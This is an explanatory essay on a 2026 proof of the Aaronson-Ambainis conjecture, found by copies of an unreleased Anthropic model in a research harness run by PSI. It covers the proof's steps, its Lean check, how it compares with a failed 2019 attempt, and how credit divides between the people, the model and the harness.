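Aaronson wrote that the conjecture "would finally answer" the question Fortnow and Rogers asked in 1998, and he and Ambainis had said much the same in their 2009 paper. But two days after his post, Blanc and colleagues wrote that the question "remains open".

Blanc and colleagues ask whether BPP ≠ BQP relative to a random oracle, and on that reading they are right. If someone proved the two classes equal with a random oracle, they would also be equal without one, and classical computers could factor large numbers efficiently. If someone proved them different in the average-case sense, PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP would have to differ without an oracle. Researchers can't prove either consequence. The two cases also leave a small gap, because the barrier doesn't cover a problem that classical computers fail to solve efficiently only on rare inputs.

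Anyone who believes that factoring is hard for classical computers should expect BPP and BQP to differ relative to a random oracle, because a quantum computer can ignore the oracle and factor numbers, like the algorithm with $T = 0$.

Aaronson, however, is asking whether a random oracle could help anyone prove that quantum computers are more powerful. Since the early 1990s, theorists had managed such proofs for specially constructed oracles by counting queries, without having to prove anything about computation without an oracle. Fortnow and Rogers's question raised the hope of doing the same with a random oracle, which is not constructed for the purpose. The theorem ends that hope for yes-or-no problems on typical inputs.

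## Whether the proof is correct

All these consequences depend on Turturean's proof being correct. Aaronson believed it before he understood it, because it had passed a Lean check and experts had gone over it. Press reports at the time were more reserved, and InternetUA pointed out that no peer-reviewed journal had published the paper. This matters less than it sounds, because journal referees rarely do more than the specialists Aaronson had in mind and almost never check every step by computer.

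Aaronson's two reasons support each other. Lean can't check whether a formal statement has its intended meaning, and human readers can miss a gap in a long argument. He had seen that happen with this same conjecture seven years earlier.

### The proof that failed in 2019

Keller and Klein (2019), in *Quantum Speedups Need Structure*, announced that some bit always has an influence of at least about $\operatorname{Var}^{24}/d^{35}$. Their idea was to have a classical algorithm read the input in small batches. At each stage, the algorithm looks for a "coalition", a small set of bits that can change the polynomial's value a lot if set in the right way. It reads those bits, substitutes their values and looks for the next coalition. A bounded polynomial of low degree can't have many separate coalitions, so on most inputs the process soon leaves a nearly constant polynomial.

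The hard part was showing that a small coalition exists. Keller and Klein split the bits into two halves at random, picked a few important ones from one half, averaged over the rest of that half, and repeated this on the other half. The size of the resulting coalition grew with the logarithm of the number of bits, which the conjecture doesn't allow. They removed the logarithm using an older theorem that a bounded polynomial of degree $d$ can be approximated well by a function of only $2^{O(d)}$ bits.

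On 20 November 2019, after his first blog post about the preprint, Aaronson worked through the whole preprint without checking some standard facts, and added a summary of the argument with the verdict "It's great!" The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili then found what looked like a fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3, which is in the section where Keller and Klein construct the coalition, the step they had called the most complex. Keller and Klein withdrew the preprint, and Aaronson had reported the bad news on his blog by 2 December.

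In 2019 Aaronson had a reasonable understanding of a proof that was wrong. He knew the subject as well as almost anyone, and the argument used the concepts he expected a proof to use. Its conclusion is now known to be true, so no counterexample to it could have revealed the error. After that, it was sensible to want more than one expert to approve a proof.

### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from earlier steps. The kernel would reject a proof with a gap like the one in Lemma 5.3, however plausible the surrounding text. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. According to Turturean, the kernel accepted both his main theorem and the corollary that restates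 it in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because a small error in it can make the theorem worthless. Suppose the formal statement required the polynomial to lie between 0 and 1 for all real values of its variables, and not just when they are 0 or 1. Only constant polynomials do that, and they have no variance, so Lean would accept a valid proof of a theorem that covers no polynomial with positive variance. The theorem would also be trivial if the exponent could be different for each polynomial, because $\varepsilon/d$ is less than 1 and a high enough power of it is smaller than any positive influence.

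The fixed exponent of 7 in Turturean's corollary rules out the second mistake. The first is easy to look for, since the statement needs only the definitions of a polynomial, its degree, its variance and the influence of a bit. A specialist can compare these with the original paper far more quickly than check a 60-page proof. The code must also contain no unproved assumptions, and Lean can list any that it uses. Outsiders can make both checks because PSI published the code.

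Turturean names only the physicist Phiala Shanahan as having commented on the formalization. It covers the theorem about polynomials but not the theorem's consequences for quantum algorithms. Those consequences depend on the 1998 result of Beals and colleagues and on Aaronson and Ambainis's own paper, both of which specialists have used for years.

A month earlier, Aaronson had been willing to rely almost entirely on Lean. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson wrote in October that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof", although apparently no human had yet understood it or nearly any of the other proofs in the release. For his own conjecture, he also had human readers. Blanc and colleagues explain the argument in their exposition, and readers without a background in the field can follow the main steps.

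### Cheap certificates

The central notion is a fractional certificate. Choose one input $x$ and give each bit a weight of zero or more. The weights form a fractional certificate for $x$ if flipping any set $S$ of bits changes the polynomial by no more than the total weight of those bits:

$$|p(x) - p(x^{S})| \le \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_x(i),$$

where $x^S$ is $x$ with the bits in $S$ flipped. The cost of the certificate is the sum of all its weights.

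Suppose the input bits to PSI's polynomial, $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, are all 1. Flipping bit 4 changes the value by 0.5, flipping bit 3 changes it by 0.1, and flipping either bit 1 or bit 2 removes the product and changes it by 0.2. The weights for bits 1 to 4 must therefore be at least 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.0. If the bits are all 0, flipping bit 1 or bit 2 alone doesn't change the value, and flipping both adds 0.2, so a weight of 0.1 on each is enough. The total is then 0.8.

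The name comes from yes-or-no functions. An ordinary certificate is a set of bits whose values determine the answer, such as two 1s when the question is whether most of three bits are 1. It corresponds to a weight of 1 on each bit in the set and 0 on the others, for a total weight of 2 in this example. Fractional weights can have a smaller total. If all three bits are 1, changing the majority takes at least two flips, so a weight of 1/2 on each bit is enough, for a total of 1.5.

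Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David proved that a polynomial of degree $d$ with values between 0 and 1 has a fractional certificate of total weight at most $(\pi^2/4)\,d^2$ at every input. For degree 2, that is just under 10. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bits. In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proved a bound for a weaker kind of certificate, but it grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. Turturean includes his own proof, with a constant twice as large, so his paper doesn't depend on Agarwal and Ben-David's.

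A short argument shows why low degree helps for single flips. Suppose we start from a given input and flip each bit whose flip alone would raise $p$, independently with probability $s$. The average value of $p$ is then a polynomial in $s$ of degree at most $d$, and it stays between 0 and 1. Its slope at $s = 0$ is the sum of the separate increases. Andrey Markov proved in 1889 that the slope of such a polynomial is at most $d^2$. The increases therefore add up to at most $d^2$, and by the same argument so do the decreases.

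To cover sets of bits as well, Turturean combines Markov's inequality, Chebyshev polynomials (the extreme cases of that inequality) and linear programming duality, which converts a limit on many separate changes into a single list of weights. The remaining steps don't use the low degree and work for any function with small certificates.

### From certificates to an influential bit

The next step concerns functions $f$ whose value is always 0 or 1. For these, the influence of a bit is simply the probability that flipping it changes the answer. Write $c(x)$ for the cost of the certificate at $x$. The inequality is

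$$\max_i \operatorname{Inf}_i(f) \ge 4 \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x)=1]}{c(x)}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x)=0]}{c(x)}\right].$$

The first average is the sum of $1/c(x)$ over the yes-inputs, divided by the total number of inputs. The second is the sum over the no-inputs, divided by the same total. If certificates for both kinds of input have small $c(x)$, both averages are large and some bit must be influential.

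The simplest test is a function that copies its first bit and ignores the others. A weight of 1 on the first bit is a certificate at every input, so every cost is 1. Half the inputs are yes-inputs, so each average is 1/2 and the right-hand side is $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. Flipping the first bit always changes the answer, so the left-hand side is 1 too.

The two sides differ for the two-bit function that is 1 only when both bits are 1. The certificate at the single yes-input has size 2, because flipping either bit changes the answer. At each of the three no-inputs, size 1 is enough. The right-hand side is $4 \times \tfrac18 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$, and each bit has influence 1/2.

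Lovett and Zhang had planned to prove the conjecture with an inequality that used certificate sizes for only yes-inputs or only no-inputs. Turturean points out that this inequality is false, as do Blanc and colleagues. The counterexample is the "tribes" function, which divides the bits into groups and outputs 1 if some group consists entirely of 1s. With 1,024 groups of 10 bits, the 10 bits of an all-1s group are a certificate for a yes-input, but each bit has an influence of only about 0.0007. As the groups get larger, the certificate grows by only 1 for each bit added to a group, while the influence shrinks exponentially. The example doesn't contradict the new inequality, because a no-input has at least one 0 in every group and needs a certificate of size at least 1,024.

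Blanc and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the inequality was new even for ordinary certificates. A similar result for the *largest* cost on each side already followed from the 2005 theorem of O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio. The proof needs average costs because its next step makes the cost of the certificates at some inputs extremely high.

### Cutting the polynomial at a threshold

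A quantum algorithm's probability $p(x)$ of answering "yes" can be anything between 0 and 1, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly. A threshold $t$ turns it into a yes-or-no function $p_t(x)$, which is 1 if $p(x)$ is above $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The old certificates still work after rescaling. If flipping some bits changes $p_t$, the value of $p$ crosses $t$ and so changes by at least $|p(x) - t|$, which means the flipped bits have at least that much total weight. Dividing all weights by $|p(x) - t|$ raises this total to at least 1, as required for a yes-or-no function. When $p(x)$ is very close to $t$, the new certificate has very large total weight, but such an input contributes little to the averages.

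If $K$ is the largest cost of the original certificates, the inequality becomes

$$\max_i \operatorname{Inf}_i(p_t) \ge \frac{4\,\mathbb{E}[(p-t)_+]\,\mathbb{E}[(t-p)_+]}{K^2},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative values count as 0. The two averages measure how far $p$ lies above and below the threshold. Both are at least a constant times the variance if $t$ is close enough to the mean.

PSI's polynomial has a mean of 0.45 and is above it exactly when bit 4 is 1, so cutting the polynomial at its mean produces a function that copies bit 4. The two averages are 0.125 each and $K$ is 1, which gives a guaranteed influence of 0.0625. The true influence of bit 4 on the cut function is 1. The guarantee is so much lower because the rescaled certificates still put weight on the other three bits, which no longer affect the output.

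The remaining step is to get from the cut function back to the polynomial. A different bit might be influential at each threshold, so Blanc and colleagues use a bound that covers all bits at once. If flipping a bit moves $p$ across the threshold $t$, then either the higher of the two values is in a narrow window just above $t$, or $p$ changes by more than the width of the window. Changes that large are rare if the bit has little influence on $p$. And if $t$ is random, few inputs have values in the window. So if no bit had much influence on $p$, there would be a threshold at which no bit had much influence on $p_t$ either, which the inequality rules out.

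### Pairs of inputs and a determinant

The inequality for yes-or-no functions is the hardest part. Its proof compares each yes-input $x$ with each no-input $y$. The overlap of the pair is the sum, over every bit on which they differ, of the bit's weight in the certificate of $x$ times its weight in the certificate of $y$.

For ordinary certificates, the overlap is always at least 1. Otherwise some input would contain the certified bits of both $x$ and $y$, and its answer would have to be both yes and no. Fractional certificates can overlap much less. For the majority function on 10,001 bits, a weight of 2/10,001 on each bit is a fractional certificate for both the string of 1s and the string of 0s, and the overlap of these two certificates is only about 0.0004.

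A small overlap forces many bits to matter. Suppose first that $y$ is the exact opposite of $x$. Starting at $x$, we try to flip each bit in turn, but skip any flip that would lead to a no-input. The walk ends at a yes-input $z$ that differs from $y$ only in the skipped bits. If we do this from every yes-input, no two walks end at the same input, and the number of walks that skip bit $i$ equals the number of yes-inputs where flipping it changes the answer, so many skips mean high influence.

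If every skipped bit has a small weight, the walk must have skipped many bits. Since $z$ is a yes-input and $y$ is a no-input, the skipped bits have a total weight of at least 1 in the certificate of $y$. If none of them weighs more than the overlap, the walk must have skipped at least 1/overlap bits, which is about 2,500 in the majority example.

So the proof has to prevent the walk from skipping heavy bits, which are those whose weight in the certificate of $y$ exceeds the overlap. The heavy bits on which $x$ and $y$ differ always have a total weight below 1 in the certificate of $x$, so flipping any combination of them at $x$ gives another yes-input. But the simple walk may already have flipped other bits when it reaches a heavy one, and may then have to skip the heavy bit. Blanc and colleagues know of no way to repair the walk directly.

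The new proof handles all ways of pairing up the yes-inputs at once, using a matrix $M$ with one row and one column for each yes-input. The entry in row $x$ and column $z$ is the product of the variables $\zeta_i$ over all bits $i$ on which $x$ and $z$ agree. The determinant of $M$ is a sum of signed products, one for each way of matching rows with columns. Each matching sends every yes-input to some yes-input. The power of $\zeta_i in its product is the number of times bit $i$ stays unflipped, and good matchings are the ones with low powers.

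Take the copying function again, with one extra bit that it ignores. The yes-inputs are 10 and 11, and in that order

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \zeta_1\zeta_2 & \zeta_1 \\ \zeta_1 & \zeta_1\zeta_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = -\zeta_1^2\,(1 - \zeta_2^2).$$

The term with the lowest powers, $-\zeta_1^2$, comes from the matching that swaps 10 and 11. That matching always flips bit 2, which doesn't affect the answer. It leaves bit 1 unflipped on two yes-inputs where flipping it would change the answer.

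Now suppose the matching must flip bit 2 at the input 10. Subtract $\zeta_2$ times the second row from the first, which becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \zeta_1(1 - \zeta_2^2) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry that would have left bit 2 unflipped is gone, and the other is now multiplied by $1 - \zeta_2^2$. Factors like this equal 1 when the variables are 0, so they don't affect the terms with the lowest powers.

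The same row operations work for any set of yes-inputs, as long as flipping the required bits never produces a no-input. The original determinant therefore has the same lowest-power terms as one that includes only matchings that flip all the required bits. At least one of these terms is nonzero, so a suitable matching exists. Applying the row operations to one bit at a time also shows that the matching leaves no bit unflipped more often than that bit's influence allows.

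David Reimer had already proved in 2000 that some matching flips all the required bits. The new part is the limit on how often the other bits stay unflipped. Turturean would still like to see a direct construction, because the determinant shows that a good matching exists but doesn't give a simple recipe for it.

The proof then extends the result from opposite pairs to all pairs of a yes-input and a no-input. The two inputs in any such pair are opposites on the bits where they differ, so the proof fixes the shared bits in every possible way and adds up the results. Finally, it uses a suitable weighting and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to turn the sum over bits into a statement about the most influential bit.

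### The bound

Turturean's sharper inequality guarantees an influence of at least a constant times $\operatorname{Var}^{5/2}/d^6$. The exposition proves only the weaker $\operatorname{Var}^8/d^{12}$, because its authors wanted a short proof and didn't try to optimise the bound. To get the stronger bound, Turturean first averages out the bits whose influence is small compared with their typical effect on $p$, then adds up the inequality over all thresholds instead of choosing one.

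The earlier bound by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, which shrinks exponentially with the degree, guarantees an influence of at least $16\operatorname{Var}^2/(d^4e^{4d})$ when the values lie between 0 and 1. The table compares the two bounds for a variance of 1/16.

| Degree | Guaranteed influence, Defant, Mastyło and Pérez | Guaranteed influence, Turturean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
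| 4 | $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 10 | $2.7 \times 10^{-23}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 20 | $7.1 \times 10^{-42}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

At degree 2 the older bound is still better, by a factor of about thirty for PSI's four-bit example. But the new bound shrinks by a factor of only 64 each time the degree doubles, and by degree 20 it is more than $10^{27}$ times as large as the old one.

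Before November, mathematicians had polynomial bounds like this only for special classes. Keller and Klein explain that if the values are all 0 or 1, some bit has an influence of at least a constant times $\operatorname{Var}/d^3$. In 2022, Nikhil Bansal, Makrand Sinha and Ronald de Wolf proved the conjecture for "completely bounded" block-multilinear forms, which stay bounded even when matrices replace the variables. Sreejata Kishor Bhattacharya showed that fixing a random selection of the bits often gives a polynomial for which the conjecture holds. In September 2026, Ivanisvili, who had found the flaw in the 2019 preprint, proved it for polynomials whose Fourier coefficients at each level all have the same size.

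The new bound is also consistent with the known result that the power on the variance must be at least 2. A proof that claimed a power of 3/2, for example, would have to be wrong.

### The experts and their disclosures

The experts Aaronson referred to are presumably Blanc and his three co-authors, since he links to their exposition in the next sentence. In the message that PSI quotes, they also wrote that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way". Their exposition is better evidence that the proof is correct than their praise is, because they had to restate each step in their own terms, and anyone who doubts a step can read their version. They also explain why simpler approaches fail, which would be hard to do without understanding the argument.

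It is less clear how independent Blanc and colleagues were. They disclose that PSI shared the proof with them and suggested the exposition, and that Aaronson put the two teams in touch. They used Anthropic's public models while preparing the exposition, but received no money from Anthropic or PSI. They don't plan to publish the exposition at a conference or in a journal.

The last disclosure matters because a related model had found the proof. If both models were prone to the same errors, the second might have led its users to overlook a gap. Lean is a good safeguard against this, since its kernel involves no language model. The four also had professional reasons to read critically, because they had published a partial result on the same question in August and endorsing a flawed proof would have hurt their reputations.

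Lean and the human readers checked somewhat different results. The exposition is enough to prove the conjecture, which requires only *some* fixed power of $\varepsilon/d$. But it relies on Agarwal and Ben-David for the cost of certificates and doesn't prove the sharper exponents. The evidence for the exact powers 5/2 and 6 is Turturean's paper, an audit by his colleague Jim Halverson and the Lean check.

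### A shorter proof

The second proof, by Huffstutler and colleagues, is only a few pages long and starts from the older claim about quantum algorithms. Suppose a yes-or-no problem has a promise that a fraction $\delta$ of all strings satisfies, and a quantum algorithm solves it with $Q$ queries. Then a classical algorithm can answer correctly on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the promised strings with at most a constant times

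$$\frac{Q^6}{(\varepsilon\delta)^2}$$

queries.

They extend the problem to strings that violate the promise, in a way that gives the extended problem low total influence and small certificates at the strings that satisfy the promise.

1. They give each promised string a list of weights. Whenever one promised string is a yes-input and another is a no-input, the two lists must share a total weight of at least 1 on the bits where the strings differ. By an earlier theorem, the cost of these lists is at most a constant times $Q^2$.
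2. They use the weights to measure how far any string is from the nearest promised yes-input. Strings closer than a certain threshold count as yes-inputs and all others as no-inputs. This never changes an answer on a promised string.
3. The classical algorithm then reads influential bits of the extended problem, one after another, until the promised strings that fit what it has read all have the same answer. If it reaches its query limit first, it outputs the more common answer.

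In the third step, they use an inequality between certificates and influence to find influential bits. This is the only part they take from Turturean, and they need only a special case, which limits the largest certificate cost on a chosen set of yes-inputs and on a chosen set of no-inputs. They prove it from scratch, also with a determinant, but their version is slightly weaker. For the function that copies one bit, it guarantees an influence of 1/4, while the original inequality gives the true value of 1.

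With no promise, $\delta$ is 1 and the limit grows as $Q^6$, the same power that Beals and colleagues obtained in 1998 for algorithms that must be right on every input. Turturean's limit grows as the eighth power, partly because his classical algorithm has the harder task of estimating a probability even when the quantum algorithm gives no clear answer.

Ashley Montanaro asked whether the method also proves the conjecture about polynomials. In an appendix, Huffstutler and colleagues show that it does, with an influence of at least a constant times $\operatorname{Var}^{12}/d^{12}$. This bound is weaker than Turturean's but still polynomial in the degree.

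The second proof uses the same central idea, the determinant argument, so it is not completely independent. If that argument had been wrong, both proofs would probably have failed. But three more researchers have worked through it closely enough to shorten it and fit it into a different framework. Their proof also doesn't cut the polynomial at many thresholds or use the averaging steps that follow, so a mistake in those parts of Turturean's paper would not affect it.

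The flaw in Keller and Klein's preprint became public less than three weeks after they posted it. Nobody appears to have published a correction to Turturean's proof in the four weeks since PSI announced it.

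## How much credit belongs to the AI model

David Turturean is the paper's sole author, but he writes in it that AI models produced its mathematical statements. Huanqiu mentioned Anthropic's unreleased model in its headline, while Swayne called the proof "AI-assisted" in his headline without naming anyone. PSI first writes in its announcement that its research system found the proof, then a few paragraphs later that "we found the proof with a research system". Aaronson congratulates Turturean, Jim Halverson, PSI and Claude without ranking them.

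Two weeks earlier, Physical Superintelligence's *Five results on Open Quantum Problems* (2026) had given first credit to "PSI researchers", who worked with the AI system. Jack Clark also credits the startup with the new proof in *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter, although he co-founded Anthropic and had more reason than most to single out the model.

### What Turturean did and what the model did

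Turturean describes the division of labour in a disclosure near the front of the paper. He "scoped the problem", built a research harness (software that assigns tasks to copies of a model, passes messages between them and tests their ideas) and ran it on PSI's computers. The copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. Some copies also supervised the others and managed their communication, so the model did much of the organising as well as the mathematics.

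Afterwards, Turturean prompted another instance to turn the results into a first draft. He reviewed and edited the draft and takes responsibility for its correctness. According to PSI's project notes, which Phoenix cites, AI models also wrote the formal proofs that Lean checked.

Turturean's sole authorship means that he takes responsibility for the paper, not that he came up with its ideas. In most mathematics papers, the same people do both. Blanc and colleagues write that Turturean discovered the proof using PSI's system, which gives him more credit than his own account does. "AI-assisted" also understates the role of AI, since all the statements in the proof came from AI models.

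Halverson's role is less clear. Aaronson names him as one of the effort's two leaders, while Turturean thanks him for discussions, an audit of the proof and comments on a draft. Both descriptions could be right if Halverson led the project but not the mathematics.

The vaguest part of the disclosure is "scoped the problem", which could mean that Turturean only chose the conjecture or that he also suggested an approach. He doesn't say whether he gave the instances any hints during the first three days. If he did, he deserves more credit for the mathematics than the disclosure gives him.

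### The run

Turturean reconstructs the order of events in an appendix. The instances found two older results in the literature before proposing any of the main steps. The first was David Reimer's inequality, which limits how likely two events are to happen for separate reasons, along with a lemma from its proof. The second was a "dual" version of that inequality by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth. The instances then set themselves the goal of extending these results to fractional certificates, and most of the proof came from that work.

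The table gives the order in which the instances first proposed each step and the order in which they first wrote down a proof of it. If steps have the same number in the last column, the instances proved them together.

| Step | Order of proposal | Order of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality linking the cost of certificates to influence | 1 | 3 |
| Adding up the inequality over all thresholds | 2 | 6 |
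| Inequality for pairs of opposite inputs | 3 | 1 |
| Inequality for all pairs of inputs | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Matching of the yes-inputs | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging out weak bits | 7 | 7 |

The instances started with the inequality they wanted and worked back to what it required. In the finished paper, the determinant inequality follows from the theorem about matching yes-inputs, but during the run the inequality came first, and the instances stated and proved the more general theorem later. People often work this way too, though readers of a finished paper rarely see it.

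The first complete proof came on the third day. It showed that some bit has an influence of at least

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}^8}{2^{23}\,\pi^{12}\,d^{12}}$$

for polynomials with values between −1 and 1. In Aaronson and Ambainis's form, this becomes $(\varepsilon/d)^{22}$. The exponent of 22 is so high mostly because it has to absorb the tiny constant. The actual powers were 8 for the variance and 12 for the degree, the same ones that Blanc and colleagues prove in their exposition.

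That was enough to settle the conjecture. PSI then asked the instances to try related open problems using the intermediate results, and the instances improved the bound while doing so. They lowered its exponent to 11 by adding up over all thresholds, an idea they had proposed early in the run, and then to 7 by averaging out the weak bits.

These improvements greatly lower the limit on classical queries. With 10 quantum queries and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the limit falls from about $7 \times 10^{103}$ with the first exponent to $1.7 \times 10^{53}$ with the second and $6.6 \times 10^{34}$ with the final one.

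Turturean doesn't date the run or say how long the improvements took. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks by 8 November, so the third day was in October at the latest. Turturean describes only the successful run. If earlier ones failed, the proof took more work than those three days.

### What came from earlier mathematicians

The instances built on at least four groups' work, and Turturean credits all of them.

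Fractional certificates, one of the main tools in the proof, are partly Aaronson's own work. Avishay Tal introduced them in 2013, and Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan did so independently. But their size is, up to a constant factor, a quantity that Aaronson had introduced in an earlier paper on quantum certificates.

Lovett and Zhang connected fractional certificates to the conjecture and proposed cutting the polynomial at a threshold. The new proof follows their plan but uses a different central inequality. Agarwal and Ben-David proved the bound on the size of certificates in a preprint from October 2024, and Turturean's own proof of that bound follows their method.

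Reimer's lemma is the closest precursor of the matching theorem. Smyth had already applied Reimer's work to this kind of question in the 2002 paper "Reimer's inequality and Tardos' conjecture", which showed that if a yes-or-no function has small certificates on most inputs, a classical algorithm can compute it on most inputs with few queries. Aaronson and Ambainis pointed out that their conjecture implies a quantum counterpart of Smyth's theorem. Anyone who followed up that remark would have found the right tools.

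The model's instances, working in the harness, contributed the extension to fractional certificates, the limit on how often the matching leaves each bit unflipped, and the combination of all this into a proof. These are the parts specialists had been missing.

### Would humans have found a proof?

Aaronson thinks it very likely that humans would have proved the conjecture "with some more years". He gives no argument for this, but some evidence supports it.

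The new proof uses Agarwal and Ben-David's bound, which had been available for only about two years. Mathematicians had therefore lacked it for most of the time they had worked on the conjecture, though they could perhaps have derived it earlier, since the method goes back to Tal. Turturean calls the proof's arguments elementary, and the most advanced tools in them are linear algebra with polynomials and a few classical inequalities.

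Interest in the problem was also growing. At least five papers on the conjecture or its consequences appeared in August and September 2026. Two of them, both from August, cover the special cases Aaronson links to in his post. Blanc and colleagues studied parallel rounds of queries. Liu and Mutreja also studied algorithms with a limited number of rounds, including ones that make a single batch of quantum queries after many classical ones.

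The August papers are weaker evidence than they seem. Neither goes through the conjecture about polynomials, and neither covers algorithms that make many quantum queries one after another. Despite progress on special cases, the best bound for general polynomials had been exponential in the degree since 2007, before Aaronson and Ambainis posed the conjecture.

The best evidence against a quick human proof comes from Huffstutler and colleagues at Stony Brook University, who found the second proof. They had already recast the conjecture in terms of extending a problem to strings that violate its promise, and they spent the four months before Turturean's result exploring this route "extensively" with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. They came up with ideas similar to those in their eventual proof, but found nothing that could serve the purpose of his certificate inequality. Four days after PSI's announcement,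 they had a complete proof that used a special case of that inequality.

The single ingredient the team lacked was the hardest part of the proof, and three specialists with good AI models had failed to find it. Still, the team had most of an argument, so one can read this as a near miss. Four months is also short compared with the years Aaronson has in mind. His belief seems reasonable if "some more years" means ten, but there is little evidence that people would have succeeded in one or two.

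It is also doubtful that humans would have proved the conjecture alone. The Stony Brook researchers were already using AI, and others would probably have done the same as the models improved. If the Stony Brook team had completed a proof, "AI-assisted" would have described it well, because they chose the route and explored it with ChatGPT's help.

### Which model it was

Neither PSI nor Anthropic appears to have named the model. PSI's announcement, Turturean's paper, and Blanc and colleagues all call it "a non-public Anthropic model". Aaronson is slightly more specific, calling it "an internal Claude model", but he gives no version. Clark could presumably have found out which model it was, but he only quotes PSI's description.

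The model may have been Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released three days after PSI's announcement. PSI could have had access to it before the release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of what the new models had done in prerelease testing, including solving two problems about black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The list doesn't include the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, though it would have fitted in well.

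That is only weak evidence against the guess. Anthropic describes the list as a selection, and it may have regarded the conjecture as PSI's result to announce. Anthropic does name its models when it reports its own work, as when *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) credited Fable 5.2 on 17 November. But an AI company can have several unreleased models at once, and the one PSI used may never be released. Turturean's wording even leaves open whether the instance that drafted the paper belonged to the same model as those that found the proof.

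### The model and the harness

As long as the model has no public name, outsiders can't repeat the run or tell how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the harness. Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what role the harness played, and Turturean reports no run without it.

Two comparisons offer indirect evidence about how much credit the model deserves. To Aaronson's surprise, the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release of 372 results. OpenAI's model had spent about three hours on each problem, whereas PSI's instances worked together for days. That might suggest that PSI succeeded because of its harness, but the two companies also used different models. A comparison with the Stony Brook team has the same problem, because the team used a different model, reported no comparable harness, and had its own preferred route to a proof.

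PSI's October results show that its research system could already produce new mathematics. One is a counterexample to a claim about which quantum processes can be part of larger reversible ones. Another answers a question about extracting entanglement from many copies of a quantum state, but only for three copies of certain states. If an older public model had been enough for these results, the harness would look more important, but PSI's summary doesn't name the model behind them either.

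A direct test would be to run the same unreleased model on the conjecture with and without the harness. Both versions would need the same total amount of computing, because several instances working for three days make far more attempts than one, and the results with the harness might be better only for that reason. Both would also need access to the older literature, including Reimer's work, but not to Turturean's paper or anything written since.

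If the model found a proof about as often without the harness as with it, the harness would deserve little credit for the discovery, though it might still have saved time. If the model succeeded only in the harness, the way Turturean divided the work would have been essential, and he would deserve more credit than someone who merely typed in the problem. Running the harness with a public model would show whether the unreleased one was necessary.

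A single run of each kind would prove little, because the outcome depends partly on chance. If the model alone had a one in ten chance of finding a proof in each run, the probability that ten runs would all fail is 35%. It would take 29 runs to bring that probability below 5%, or 87 days of running time at three days each. It would be quicker to test how often the model alone reaches the idea of extending Reimer's inequality and its dual to fractional certificates, since most of the proof developed from that idea.

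Even a perfect experiment might not show what percentage of the credit belongs to the model and what percentage to the harness. If the unreleased model never succeeded without the harness, and the harness never succeeded with any other model, both would have been necessary, and there would be no meaningful way to divide the credit.
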